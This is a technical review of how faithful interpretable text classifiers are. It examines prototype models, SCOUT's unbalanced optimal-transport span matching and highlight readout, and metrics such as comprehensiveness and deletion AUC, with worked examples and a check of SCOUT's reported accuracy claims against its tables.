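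Even when it uses similarities, the proposed ranking can pick the wrong prototype. Suppose one prototype adds 3.0 to both "negative" and "positive", while another adds 2.76 to "negative" alone. The first ranks higher, but removing it leaves the probability of "negative" at 94%, while removing the second reduces it to 50%. Ranking prototypes by the difference between their contributions to the two classes would be better. The repaired proto-lm doesn't need this, because each of its prototypes contributes only to its own class.

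Two further experiments tested repaired models on other data. The repairs made models trained on short film-review sentences more accurate on full IMDb reviews and on tweets, especially when the models had many prototypes. But accuracy usually dropped sharply when Koulogeorge and colleagues projected many prototypes onto a small set of training texts. They attribute this to prototypes becoming less distinct when they all draw on the same few texts.

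### Removing prototypes as a test

Koulogeorge and colleagues argue about faithfulness from the structure of the calculation instead of measuring it, and say that no existing metric suits explanations made of whole training examples. Earlier papers had tried to adapt the usual removal tests.

Friedrich and colleagues removed the top-ranked prototype for each film review in the test set and let the model classify the review with the other nine. Accuracy fell from 80.1% to 69.7% with SBERT, a sentence encoder, and from 84.6% to 49.9% with GPT-2. They conclude that the prototypes contribute faithfully to the classification.

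The drops in accuracy show that the top prototype mattered a great deal. But when the ranking comes from the model's own formula, that prototype's contribution is already known exactly, and the test mainly measures how much of the prediction rests on one prototype. A model that divided its score evenly among five prototypes would lose little accuracy when one was removed, but ranking them by contribution would be just as faithful. The near-total collapse in accuracy with GPT-2 therefore does not show that its explanations are better than SBERT's.

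The test also ignores the text that users see. Replacing every displayed review with a random sentence would leave all four accuracy figures unchanged.

In the proto-lm paper, Xie and colleagues adapted comprehensiveness and sufficiency by removing or keeping the 1% to 50% of prototypes most similar to the input, instead of words. The predicted class's score fell further as they removed more of these prototypes, while removing the least similar ones made little difference. This is good evidence that closeness to prototypes matters in proto-lm, but Koulogeorge and colleagues object that the test does not involve the displayed texts. They accept that it would be meaningful after projection, because removing a prototype would then also remove the encoding of its displayed text.

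Friedrich and colleagues also applied the usual word-based measures, using words that people had marked as evidence in film reviews. With SBERT, comprehensiveness was 0.22 and sufficiency was −0.08. These scores show that the model depends on words that people consider important, but they don't test the prototypes, which weren't used to select the words.

The displayed examples may also account for only a small share of the score, even if they are ranked correctly. Xie and colleagues found that accuracy kept improving up to about 1,000 prototypes on some tasks, but they showed people only five in their user study.

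Prototypes may not account for the whole score. *Prototype Language Models*, a July 2026 paper, separates the contributions of prototypes from a residual, the part of the output that the prototypes don't explain. If a score of 2.76 consisted of 0.50 from prototypes and 2.26 from the residual, even a perfect account of the prototypes would explain less than a fifth of the score. Models such as ProtoTEx have no such residual, because their class scores come only from the prototype layer.

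### Similar to the encoder, or similar to a reader

After both repairs, if a model has suitable similarities and weights, it can be accurate to say that its "negative" score rose by 2.40 because the review's encoding is near that of a certain training review. The repairs don't explain why the two encodings are near each other, which depends on an encoder as opaque as any other language model. Koulogeorge and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, and Xie and colleagues say the same of proto-lm.

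The limitation is serious because the encoder can do most of the classifying. Training rewards it for placing texts of the same class together. In an extreme case, it would encode every negative review identically. Closeness to a negative prototype would then mean only that the encoder had already classified the review as negative, and any negative review would serve equally well as the displayed example. A selector that classifies a text and passes on a comma fails in a similar way, but a displayed review looks much more plausible as an explanation.

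ProtoTEx has a single prototype for sentences without propaganda, and Das and colleagues found that these sentences were associated only with that prototype. The training text nearest to the prototype is therefore the same for all of them, whatever they are about. An explanation that begins with that text correctly identifies the closest prototype but gives no information specific to the sentence being classified.

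Where the examples do vary, a reader may misjudge what they have in common with the input. ProtoTEx correctly detected propaganda in a sentence about a "feeding frenzy" over a scandal involving the American senator Al Franken. One of the matching training texts mentioned Donald Trump and a "witch hunt", and another included a question about what the FBI thought people would say. Das and colleagues highlight the loaded phrases in these texts, which makes the match look sensible, but they note that the model didn't produce the highlights. The texts also share the subject of American political scandal, so a reader can't tell from the explanation whether the encoder responded to the phrasing or the subject.

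Showing the matching span helps a reader notice an odd match but doesn't explain it. In the negative review that Wei and Zhu use to illustrate ProtoLens, one extracted span is "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours". The sentences that represent the matching prototype are about viewers who had to force themselves to keep watching, and one reads "I stopped watching it halfway through". This match had the highest similarity of the three shown, at 0.676. But the reviewer says that he likes disaster films and chose to watch this one, and sitting through a whole film is very different from abandoning it. Perhaps the encoder responded to the general idea of how long someone watched. A whole-document comparison would have hidden the mismatch.

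Studies with users suggest that the training examples used to represent prototypes are a weak guide to what a model will do. Das and colleagues asked people to predict ProtoTEx's output from five training texts that represented its closest prototypes. Participants were right 50% of the time, compared with 43.3% when the texts were random. Guessing would have given 40%, since the five possible answers included two for each class and a "don't know".

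Xie and colleagues got a much higher figure for proto-lm. Participants who saw its prototypes correctly predicted 90.0% of its outputs on film-review sentences, compared with 87.3% for those who saw LIME's word scores. With three participants and 50 sentences, that difference is four judgements out of 150. The displayed texts also come from the class that each prototype belongs to, so participants who see five positive reviews can guess that the prediction is positive without learning what caused it.

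The examples can persuade people even when the model is wrong. In a second study by Das and colleagues, participants judged whether sentences contained propaganda. Without help, they were right 59% of the time. On sentences that ProtoTEx had misclassified, their accuracy was 38% when they saw its examples and 26% when they also saw its prediction. Neither repair addresses this, because an example can represent the calculation accurately and still support a wrong answer.

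## Why can matching a whole document to a prototype give misleading evidence?

Most of the text in a review is unrelated to its verdict. A model that encodes the review as a single vector mixes this background text into the comparison with a prototype. Comparing separate spans should help, but only if the model can leave some of them unmatched. If every span has to match some part of the prototype, the background spans are matched too. A highlight based on how much of each span was matched then shows only the weights the spans had before matching, whatever the prototype contains.

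In *SCOUT*, Jia, Zheng and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier prototype models mainly for forced matching. Their model, also called SCOUT, lets spans go partly unmatched. The criticism applies most exactly to balanced optimal transport. It fits ProtoTEx less well, for example, because ProtoTEx doesn't align spans at all.

### Matching as moving weight

Optimal transport compares two collections by determining how mass should move from one to the other (Peyré, 2025, *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*). Here the collections are the spans of a review and the parts of a prototype.

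Suppose a model keeps four spans of the film review and gives them weights that add up to 1. The prototype represents negative reviews and has two parts, each with a weight of 0.5. The cost of matching a span to a prototype part is the distance between their vectors. The table shows invented weights and costs, and the balanced plan with the lowest total cost.

| Span | Weight | Cost to "a plot that bores you" | Cost to "waste of an evening" | Weight sent to "a plot that bores you" | Weight sent to "waste of an evening" |
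|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a tedious mess" | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0 |
| "a half-empty cinema" | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.20 |
| "photography is handsome" | 0.20 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "village for the winter" | 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The last two columns are the transport plan. In symbols, balanced transport looks for the plan T that minimises

Σ Tᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ, subject to Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ = aᵢ and Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ = bⱼ

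Here Tᵢⱼ is the weight that span i sends to part j, and Cᵢⱼ is the cost per unit of weight. Each span i must send its full weight aᵢ, and each part j must receive its full weight bⱼ.

All 0.40 of the weight on "A tedious mess" goes to the complaint about the plot. That complaint must receive 0.50 in total, and taking the remaining 0.10 from "photography is handsome" adds the least to the total distance. The plan therefore matches praise for the photography to a complaint about the plot only because the weights have to add up.

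The total cost is 0.55, and "a tedious mess" accounts for only 0.04 of it. The rest comes from spans that fit neither part well. These spans may not change the prediction, because they may add about as much to the cost of matching a positive prototype. But if "village for the winter" is slightly closer to the positive prototype, that difference also counts towards the prediction.

### A highlight that doesn't depend on the prototype

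One can turn a plan into a highlight by adding up each row and colouring the spans by their totals. In the example, the totals are 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. These are the weights the spans started with, because the condition Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ = aᵢ fixes every row total regardless of the costs.

Replacing the prototype with one about hotel plumbing would raise the total cost and rearrange the cells, but the highlight would stay the same, as it would with a positive prototype. The colours show how much weight the model gave each span before the comparison, but a reader would think they show which words resembled the prototype.

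The individual cells of a balanced plan do depend on the prototype. They show that the plan matched "a tedious mess" with the complaint about the plot and "a half-empty cinema" with the wasted evening. Adding up the cells in each row discards that information.

### Attention weights also add up to one

Softmax attention has a similar limitation. It turns a list of scores s into weights that add up to 1, using the formula exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ). The exponential of any number is positive, so every word gets some weight. *Sparse and Structured Visual Attention* (2020) notes that softmax gives some weight even to irrelevant regions of an image, and suggests that many small weights may distract the model.

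*From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) proposes sparsemax, a replacement for softmax that can give a weight of exactly zero. For scores of 2, 0.5, 0 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.15, 0.09 and 0.09, while sparsemax gives 1, 0, 0 and 0. An explanation can safely omit words whose weight is exactly zero. *EntmaxKV* (2026), which is about making language models faster, proves that dropping zero-weight positions leaves the output of the attention step unchanged for entmax, a family of functions that includes sparsemax. Under softmax, dropping any position makes the output an approximation.

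But sparsemax weights still add up to 1. If all four scores are 0 because none of the spans contains a verdict, both functions give each span a weight of 0.25, so the weights can't show that nothing in the text was relevant.

SCOUT also uses softmax to set the spans' initial weights. If it used balanced transport, its highlight would therefore be the kind of attention heat-map that Jain and Wallace criticised, even though the model then compares the spans with prototypes.

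### Earlier ways to leave text unmatched

Swanson, Yu and Lei (2020), in *Rationalizing Text Matching*, used transport to compare pairs of documents, such as two forum posts about the same problem. They added dummy points, which absorb unused weight without penalty, so real spans could stay unmatched. In one version, the user sets the exact number of matched pairs, k.

With k = 1, the film review would match only "a tedious mess" to "a plot that bores you", at a cost of 0.1. With k = 2, the optimal solution adds a match between "a half-empty cinema" and "waste of an evening". A fixed k can therefore also force a poor match, though on a smaller scale. Swanson and colleagues chose k for each dataset by looking at alignments in held-out data.

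The rationales were very short. On pairs of news articles, a model using six matched pairs ranked the right article first 96.6% of the time. Ordinary attention reached 96.3% with an average of 637 active pairs, and sparsemax attention reached 97.1% with 330.

A second experiment tested the models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When only the pairs whose weights exceeded a threshold were kept, accuracy fell from 82.1% to 76.3% for ordinary attention and from 75.0% to 63.5% for sparsemax attention. The model limited to three matched pairs scored 81.3%. The small weights that an attention heat-map leaves out can evidently contribute substantially to the prediction.

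Arase, Bao and Yokoi (2023), in *Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Unbalanced Word Alignment*, directly measured the harm from forced matching. They aligned words between pairs of sentences and compared the results with human alignments, using an F1 score that also gave credit for correctly leaving words unmatched. In the dataset with the most unmatched words, 63.8% of words had no counterpart in the other sentence.

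| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Balanced transport | 20.6 |
| Balanced transport with entropy and a cut-off | 88.8 |
| Unbalanced transport with entropy and a cut-off | 90.2 |
| Partial transport with entropy and a cut-off | 92.2 |

The entropy term spreads weight more smoothly over the transport plan, the cut-off deletes the plan's small cells, and partial transport matches only a chosen share of the weight. Balanced transport, which forces all the weight to be matched, performed very badly by itself, but with entropy and a cut-off it came within two points of unbalanced transport.

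A plausible reason is that a word with no counterpart has its weight spread thinly over many words, and the cut-off then removes each small cell. This depends on applying the cut-off to individual cells, as Arase and colleagues did. If they had summed each row first, every unmatched word would have regained its full weight.

### From text to class score in SCOUT

SCOUT first encodes the text with a pretrained language model such as RoBERTa. It then lists every span of one to five words, which gives 165 spans for the 35-word film review. A small network called the scoring head scores each span. SCOUT keeps the 50 highest-scoring spans and turns their scores into weights with softmax.

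SCOUT's top-50 rule removes most of the background before any prototype is involved. A 700-word review has 3,490 spans, and the rule discards almost 99% of them. Jia and colleagues criticise rationale extractors because all-or-nothing selection can lose useful context, but SCOUT's rule is also all-or-nothing. Unbalanced transport affects only the 50 spans that remain.

Each class has ten prototypes, and each prototype consists of five vectors. For a task with two classes, SCOUT therefore computes 20 transport plans per text, each with up to 50 rows and five columns. It chooses each plan to minimise

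J(T) = Σ Tᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ + ε Σ Tᵢⱼ (log Tᵢⱼ − 1) + ρ₁ KL(r ‖ a) + ρ₂ KL(s ‖ b)

The first term is the cost of the matches, as before. The second, the entropy term, makes the plan change smoothly during training. The last two replace the strict rules of balanced transport with penalties, where r and s are the row and column totals. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ [xᵢ log(xᵢ/yᵢ) − xᵢ + yᵢ], which is zero when x and y are equal and grows as they move apart. SCOUT sets ε to 0.1 and both penalty weights to 1. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) notes that infinite weights would bring back balanced transport.

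The plan that minimises J has the form

Tᵢⱼ = uᵢ × exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε) × vⱼ

SCOUT finds u and v by updating them in turn, for 20 rounds:

uᵢ ← [ aᵢ / Σⱼ exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε) vⱼ ]^(ρ/(ρ+ε))

vⱼ ← [ bⱼ / Σᵢ exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε) uᵢ ]^(ρ/(ρ+ε))

This is a version of the Sinkhorn algorithm, which Pham, Le and colleagues (2020) analyse in *On Unbalanced Optimal Transport*. In balanced transport the exponent is 1, so each update makes the row or column totals exactly right. In SCOUT it is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so each update corrects them only partly.

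The distance between the text and the prototype is the minimum value of J. SCOUT combines the ten distances for each class with a soft minimum, which gives the closest prototypes the most influence. It then converts the results into class probabilities.

After each pass through the training data, SCOUT also projects each prototype vector onto the nearest training span from the same class. This step reduced accuracy in some older prototype models, but SCOUT scored 95.3% with it and 94.8% without it. The large supply of spans probably helps. If SCOUT draws on the 50 best spans from each IMDb review, each class has more than half a million candidates, so a prototype is likely to have a close neighbour.

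To produce a rationale, SCOUT adds up the rows of a plan and divides each span's total equally among its words. A word in several spans gets a share from each. SCOUT then keeps the top-scoring words that make up 90% of the total.

The overlap puts words at the edges of a text at a disadvantage. A word in the middle belongs to 15 spans of up to five words, while the last word belongs to only five. If every possible span had the same matched weight, the last word ("mess" in the film review) would get less than half the score of a word in the middle.

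An optional step then merges very short fragments with their neighbours or widens them by one word on each side. Some words may therefore be highlighted only to make the rationale easier to read.

### Background text keeps some of its weight

In Jia and colleagues' formula, every cell is a product of three positive numbers, so every span that reaches the transport step gets a positive matched weight. This contradicts their statement that only spans with a meaningful resemblance to a prototype receive any transport weight.

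How much weight a poor match keeps is easiest to calculate when a span has the same cost, c, to every part of the prototype. Inserting the update for uᵢ into the plan and adding up the row gives

rᵢ = aᵢ^(ρ/(ρ+ε)) × exp(−c/(ρ+ε)) × constant

Because the constant is the same for every span, the matched weight under SCOUT's settings is proportional to a^0.91 × exp(−0.91c). A span with a cost of 1.0 keeps about 44% as much weight as an equally weighted span with a cost of 0.1. The paper doesn't report this figure, but it follows from the paper's formula and settings.

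For the poor match to fall to 1% of the good one, their costs would have to differ by about 5. Some distance measures may allow a difference that large, but cosine distance, a common choice, never exceeds 2, so the poor match would still be at least 16% of the good one.

The exponent of 0.91 also slightly evens out the weights that the scoring head gives to spans. If one span starts with ten times the weight of another and their costs are equal, it ends with about eight times the matched weight.

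Applying SCOUT's objective to the four spans gives matched weights of 0.45, 0.16, 0.12 and 0.12, for a total of 0.85. The weight of "a tedious mess" rises to 0.45 because the penalties allow increases as well as reductions. The other three spans make up 47% of the matched weight, compared with 60% under balanced transport.

The 90% rule hides even this improvement. The four spans contain 13 words, and balanced and unbalanced transport both produce an 11-word rationale that includes two words from "village for the winter". A real scoring head may give the verdict much more weight, which would shorten the rationale. But a rule based on a share of the total always selects some words, even if every match is poor.

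Other penalties can separate good matches from bad ones more sharply. Peyré contrasts the Kullback–Leibler penalty, which scales weights smoothly, with total variation. Total variation penalises the absolute difference between totals and comes closer to either keeping or dropping weights. The entropy term would still keep every cell of the plan above zero, so SCOUT would also need a cut-off or a different way of smoothing the plan.

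### What the highlight leaves out

SCOUT's distance includes penalties for unmatched weight, so SCOUT can reject a class because too little of the text matched its prototypes. The highlight doesn't show this, because SCOUT divides the matched weights by their total before choosing the words.

The effect is larger than it may appear, because the total matched weight determines the distance. At the minimum of J, every cell satisfies

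Cᵢⱼ + ε log Tᵢⱼ + ρ₁ log(rᵢ/aᵢ) + ρ₂ log(sⱼ/bⱼ) = 0

Multiplying this by Tᵢⱼ, adding up all the cells and substituting the result into J cancels the costs and logarithms. With SCOUT's settings and weights that initially add up to 1 on both sides, this leaves

distance = 2 − 2.1 × total matched weight

Pham and colleagues also report that the minimum of this kind of objective is linked to the total weight. This link means that a prototype is close to a text exactly when a lot of weight is matched between them. The SCOUT paper doesn't use this link.

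Suppose a text has 50 equally weighted spans and the prototype has five equally weighted parts. The total matched weight is 1.24 if every span is at distance 0.1 from every part, and 0.81 if every distance is 1.0. (The entropy term can push the total above 1.) The highlights are identical in both cases because each span has the same share of the total.

The formula also gives a more accurate way to explain a prediction. With one prototype per class, the difference between the two distances is 2.1 times the difference in total matched weight, and each span's contribution can be calculated from its two row totals. The table adds an invented positive prototype. Each of its parts has a matching cost of 0.2 with "photography is handsome" and 1.0 with the other spans.

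| Span | Share of highlight | Weight matched to negative prototype | Weight matched to positive prototype | Contribution to the lead of "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a tedious mess" | 53% | 0.45 | 0.24 | +0.45 |
| "a half-empty cinema" | 19% | 0.16 | 0.13 | +0.07 |
| "photography is handsome" | 14% | 0.12 | 0.26 | −0.30 |
| "village for the winter" | 14% | 0.12 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| Total | 100% | 0.85 | 0.76 | +0.20 |

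The contributions come from unrounded weights. "Photography is handsome" counted strongly against the negative prediction and "village for the winter" made almost no difference, but the highlight gives both phrases the same share, as if they supported the prediction equally. SCOUT already calculates the numbers needed to show this, but its readout uses a single plan. With ten prototypes per class, the calculation would also have to account for how much each prototype influenced the soft minimum.

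Influence can be spread across several prototypes. In one example from Jia and colleagues, a review about animation activates six positive prototypes, with link weights from 0.115 to 0.158. If these weights are shares of the total, the strongest prototype accounts for less than a sixth of it, so showing only that prototype's text would leave most of the match unexplained.

### Balanced and unbalanced versions compared

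Jia and colleagues trained versions of SCOUT with one component changed at a time. The results appear to be averages over their seven datasets, which cover reviews, encyclopedia topics and consumer complaints.

| Version | Accuracy | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Words or word pieces in rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCOUT | 95.3% | 0.29 | 14.3 |
| Balanced transport | 94.5% | 0.33 | 19.8 |
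| Single tokens instead of spans | 94.7% | 0.34 | 21.5 |
| No regularisation | 95.1% | 0.30 | 28.4 |
| No projection | 94.8% | 0.31 | 15.2 |

Unbalanced transport did better than balanced transport on all three measures. On Steam game reviews, which are informal and noisy, Jia and colleagues found that balanced transport clearly reduced faithfulness. On the simpler encyclopedia topics, all versions did about equally well. This fits the idea that forcing a whole document to match a prototype does more harm when the document contains a lot of background text.

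But other parts of the design matter at least as much. Using single tokens instead of spans raised deletion AUC slightly more than balanced transport did. Removing regularisation, a set of training penalties that includes one for long rationales, doubled rationale length to 28.4 tokens, even with unbalanced transport. With balanced transport and the penalties kept, the length was 19.8 tokens. Unbalanced matching therefore helps shorten rationales but isn't enough by itself.

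The number of spans that SCOUT keeps also affects rationale length. On Yelp reviews, Jia and colleagues varied this number from 20 to 100, and the average rationale ranged from 9.8 to 18.7 tokens. The length nearly doubled, though they describe the increase as marginal. If unbalanced transport removed nearly all the background, adding lower-scoring spans should have lengthened the rationales much less. Accuracy stayed between 96.7% and 97.1%, so the extra spans did little to improve the predictions.

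The deletion scores also come from separately trained classifiers, so they aren't strictly comparable. A cleaner test would use one trained SCOUT model to compare highlights based on the initial weights with those based on the row totals. The classifier would be the same in both cases, so any difference would come from the transport step.

Jia and colleagues also varied the exponent ρ/(ρ+ε), which determines how strictly the plan must preserve the initial weights. Across datasets, values around 0.9 gave the best results. Balanced transport, where the exponent is 1.0, did consistently worse, particularly on consumer complaints and IMDb reviews. The differences in accuracy were small, with the plotted values for IMDb ranging from roughly 91.8% to 92.6%.

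The table shows how the exponent affects the filtering if ε stays at 0.1 and only the matching penalty changes. These figures come from the formula for rᵢ, not from the paper.

| Exponent | Matching penalty | Weight kept at cost 1.0, relative to cost 0.1 | Ten-to-one preference of the scoring head becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | infinite | 100% | 10 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 41% | 7.9 to 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.23 | 7% | 5.0 to 1 |
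| 0.5 | 0.10 | 1% | 3.2 to 1 |

On this reading, the best setting filters background text only mildly, and settings that nearly eliminate it did worse. One possible reason is that a lower penalty also weakens the scoring head's weighting, so spans it scored as unimportant regain some weight. The paper doesn't state whether the penalty or the entropy setting changed in the sweep. If the penalty stayed at 1 and ε increased, the filtering would have weakened at lower exponents, with the poor match keeping 64% at an exponent of 0.5.

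The sweep supports allowing some weight to go unmatched, but it doesn't show that SCOUT isolates the decisive evidence, since a moderate reduction in background weight would be enough to explain the improvement.

### Words outside the span

SCOUT encodes the whole text before it extracts spans, so unlike a model that encodes only the selected words, it does not guarantee that other words had no effect on a span's vector. A high matched weight shows that the span's vector was close to the prototype, but words outside the span may have contributed to that closeness.

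A prototype's vector may also reflect text that the reader doesn't see. One of the negative prototype texts that Jia and colleagues list for Yelp is "What do you want me to do about it?" That sentence contains no complaint about a restaurant. It probably comes from an account of a rude employee, and its vector may reflect the rest of that account.

That example also has nine words, although SCOUT limits spans to five. Seven of the ten prototype texts in the list exceed this limit, and the longest has 18 words. Jia and colleagues may have added the surrounding words for readability or used other settings for this list. If they added words, the displayed text does not exactly match the span whose encoding the model used, which is the kind of mismatch projection was supposed to remove.

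### A clear explanation of a wrong answer

Jia and colleagues describe a positive Yelp review that SCOUT classified as negative. The reviewer praises a "perfect dive bar" with greasy food, grungy people and cheap beer, and says they stop by every couple of weeks and recommend it. SCOUT picked out the descriptions of the food and the people and matched them to negative prototypes with texts such as "overpriced and greasy" and "staff was rude".

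Jia and colleagues present the case as an example of a model that "fails transparently". They attribute the error to SCOUT not having learned about dive bars, where descriptions such as "greasy" can be praise. A developer can see from the explanation that SCOUT treated the word as a complaint, and could add reviews of similar bars to the training data.

The matches don't establish that diagnosis. The review also contains praise that needs no special knowledge to understand, including "perfect" and the reviewer's recommendation. The scoring head may have left those spans out of the top 50 or given them little weight, or the spans may have matched the positive prototypes poorly. Each fault would need a different repair. To tell them apart, a developer would need the initial weights and the plans for both classes as well as the highlight.

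Someone who saw only the highlighted words would have little reason to suspect a mistake, because "greasy" and "grungy" look like good evidence for a negative review and the displayed prototypes appear to confirm it. The explanation may accurately describe what SCOUT matched, but it leaves out the praise that would have shown the reader that the prediction was wrong.

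## Do span-selecting models explain more faithfully than post-hoc methods?

Jia and colleagues claim, based on a comparison on seven datasets, that SCOUT's explanations are significantly more faithful than those of rationale extractors and post-hoc methods. Five of the datasets contain positive and negative reviews of films (IMDB), Amazon products, Yelp businesses, hotels and Steam games. The other two are DBPedia, which contains encyclopedia entries about people, animals, buildings and natural places, and a set of consumer complaints about four kinds of financial service.

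SCOUT's baselines are three rationale extractors (RNP, HardKuma and L2X), three prototype models and one post-hoc method, integrated gradients. The table gives averages over the seven datasets.

| Method | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Tokens in rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 31.8 |
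| RNP | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 18.9 |
| HardKuma | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 16.7 |
| L2X | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 19.4 |
| ProtoTEx | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 22.8 |
| ProtoryNet | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 21.9 |
| ProtoLens | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 21.3 |
| SCOUT | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 14.3 |

SCOUT has the best result in every column and integrated gradients the worst. Rationale length can't explain the gap in comprehensiveness. Removing more words usually lowers the probability further, but removing the rationales from integrated gradients lowered it less than removing SCOUT's, even though they were more than twice as long.

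SCOUT's lead over HardKuma is much smaller, at 0.03 on deletion AUC, and it varies by dataset. Jia and colleagues describe SCOUT's deletion AUC on consumer complaints as only comparable to that of the other methods, although its rationales were shorter.

Results from integrated gradients alone are weak evidence about post-hoc attribution in general, and it is not the strongest choice of method. Occlusion, for example, had a much better deletion AUC on the IMDb Transformer that Guo and colleagues tested. Jia and colleagues don't say which classifier integrated gradients was explaining. The long rationales from integrated gradients result partly from the 90% rule, which penalises methods that spread their scores thinly.

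The comparison has no sufficiency score, although Jia and colleagues say they strictly follow ERASER, which uses both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. They call SCOUT's rationales "semantically sufficient" because the model is accurate. But SCOUT classifies from 50 spans, each encoded with the whole text as context, so its accuracy doesn't show that the 14 highlighted tokens would be enough.

### Accuracy in the text and in the table

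Some of the accuracy claims in the SCOUT paper's text don't match its results, shown here as percentages.

| Dataset | RoBERTa | HardKuma | L2X | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 94.4 | 92.3 | 91.9 | 92.6 |
| Amazon | 95.9 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 94.8 |
| Yelp | 97.5 | 96.3 | 96.5 | 96.9 |
| Hotel | 98.5 | 96.8 | 96.6 | 97.0 |
| Steam | 96.0 | 93.8 | 93.6 | 94.1 |
| DBPedia | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 99.8 |
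| Consumer complaints | 94.1 | 93.2 | 92.6 | 95.0 |
| Average | 96.6 | 95.1 | 94.9 | 95.7 |

The gap between SCOUT and RoBERTa, a conventional classifier, is 1.8 points on IMDB and 0.6 on Yelp, although Jia and colleagues write that it is within 0.5% on both. SCOUT's average leads over methods such as HardKuma and L2X are about 0.6 and 0.8 points, not the 2% to 3% they claim. Only one of the 14 individual leads reaches 2 points, the 2.4-point lead over L2X on consumer complaints.

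SCOUT is the most accurate interpretable model, or tied for first, on all seven datasets, and it beats RoBERTa on consumer complaints. Jia and colleagues claim a lead of 2% to 3% and attribute it to unbalanced transport, which they say preserves context that yes-or-no selection discards. But the actual lead is 0.6 points, which is much weaker support for that explanation.

These discrepancies don't change the faithfulness scores, but they are a reason to check the paper's other claims against its data. An appendix also mentions a human evaluation in "Section 6", but the paper ends at Section 5.

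### A perfect explanation can get a lower score

Deletion AUC, insertion AUC and comprehensiveness all depend on how a classifier's probability changes when words are removed. SCOUT, HardKuma and ProtoTEx are different classifiers, and each one's explanations are scored using its own probabilities. A higher score may therefore reflect a more faithful explanation or just a classifier whose probability falls more easily.

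Edin and colleagues demonstrate this with two models simple enough that the correct explanation is known. Each model adds up fixed amounts for the words present in a four-word text, and both output 1.0 for the full text.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Comprehensiveness of the correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Second model | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.90 |

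The amounts are the correct word scores. If we remove words from the first model's text in order of importance, the total fall in output is 0.4 after the first word, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the second model, the total falls are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second gets a better score because its model relies mainly on one word.

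An incorrect explanation of the second model can even score higher than the correct explanation of the first. Suppose the explanation ranks word 1 second in importance, although the second model ignores that word. The falls become 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0, which average 0.80, above the first model's 0.75.

Comprehensiveness also depends on how a model combines words. Edin and colleagues describe a model that adds 0.7 if either word 1 or word 2 is present and 0.3 if either word 3 or word 4 is present. A second version requires both words of each pair. The best possible ranking for the either-word model has a comprehensiveness of 0.60, while the worst for the both-words model has 0.65. Comparing raw scores would therefore favour any explanation of the both-words model, even one that ranked its words backwards.

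### Confidence changes the score

A classifier's confidence can also change these scores without changing its predictions or explanations. SCOUT multiplies its distances by a setting called β before turning them into probabilities. If the distances favour "negative" by 1.0 for a full review and by 0.1 after the rationale is removed, then with β at 1 the probability of "negative" falls from 73% to 52%, so comprehensiveness is 0.21. With β at 5, the probability falls from 99% to 62%, so comprehensiveness is 0.37.

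This example also exposes a puzzle in SCOUT's results, because the paper's listed settings keep its probability from exceeding about 84% in a two-class task or 64% in a four-class task. Jia and colleagues list β as 1 and use cosine distances, which range from 0 to 2. With their other settings, the total matched weight for one text can differ between prototypes by at most about 0.80, so the distances to two classes can differ by at most about 1.7. The probability limits follow from this maximum difference and the paper's formulas, though the paper doesn't mention them.

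Removing all the evidence from a review should bring a two-class probability back to around 0.5, a fall of at most 0.34. An average comprehensiveness of 0.64 would require most texts to look strongly like another class once their rationales are removed. It seems more likely that the experiments used a higher β than the one listed or a different way of calculating the score. Either would make SCOUT's 0.64 harder to compare with HardKuma's 0.58.

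### Putting classifiers on the same scale

Edin and colleagues propose dividing each classifier's score by the range it could have achieved:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

The limits come from removing the words of the same text in different orders. In the four-word example, both models' correct explanations now score 1.0, and the second model's incorrect explanation scores 0.82. For comprehensiveness, a normalised score measures how close an explanation's ranking is to the best ranking for that classifier and text.

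The limits differ widely between real classifiers. Edin and colleagues found the upper limits mentioned earlier by trying every possible order on 339 Yelp reviews of at most 12 words or word pieces. The limit was about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for RoBERTa but poor for BERT.

Edin and colleagues cannot try every order for longer texts, so they use a search like Zhou and Shah's, which keeps only the most promising partial orders. They then use Kendall's correlation to compare the rankings before and after normalisation. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

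| Dataset | Attribution methods: comprehensiveness | Attribution methods: sufficiency | Classifiers: comprehensiveness | Classifiers: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| IMDB | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| AG News | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

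Normalisation barely changes which attribution method looks best on a given classifier, but it can change which classifier appears to have the most faithful explanations. A correlation of 0.25, as on AG News, means only about five in eight pairs of classifiers keep their order. The experiments used twelve classifiers in total, so each correlation is computed from only a few of them.

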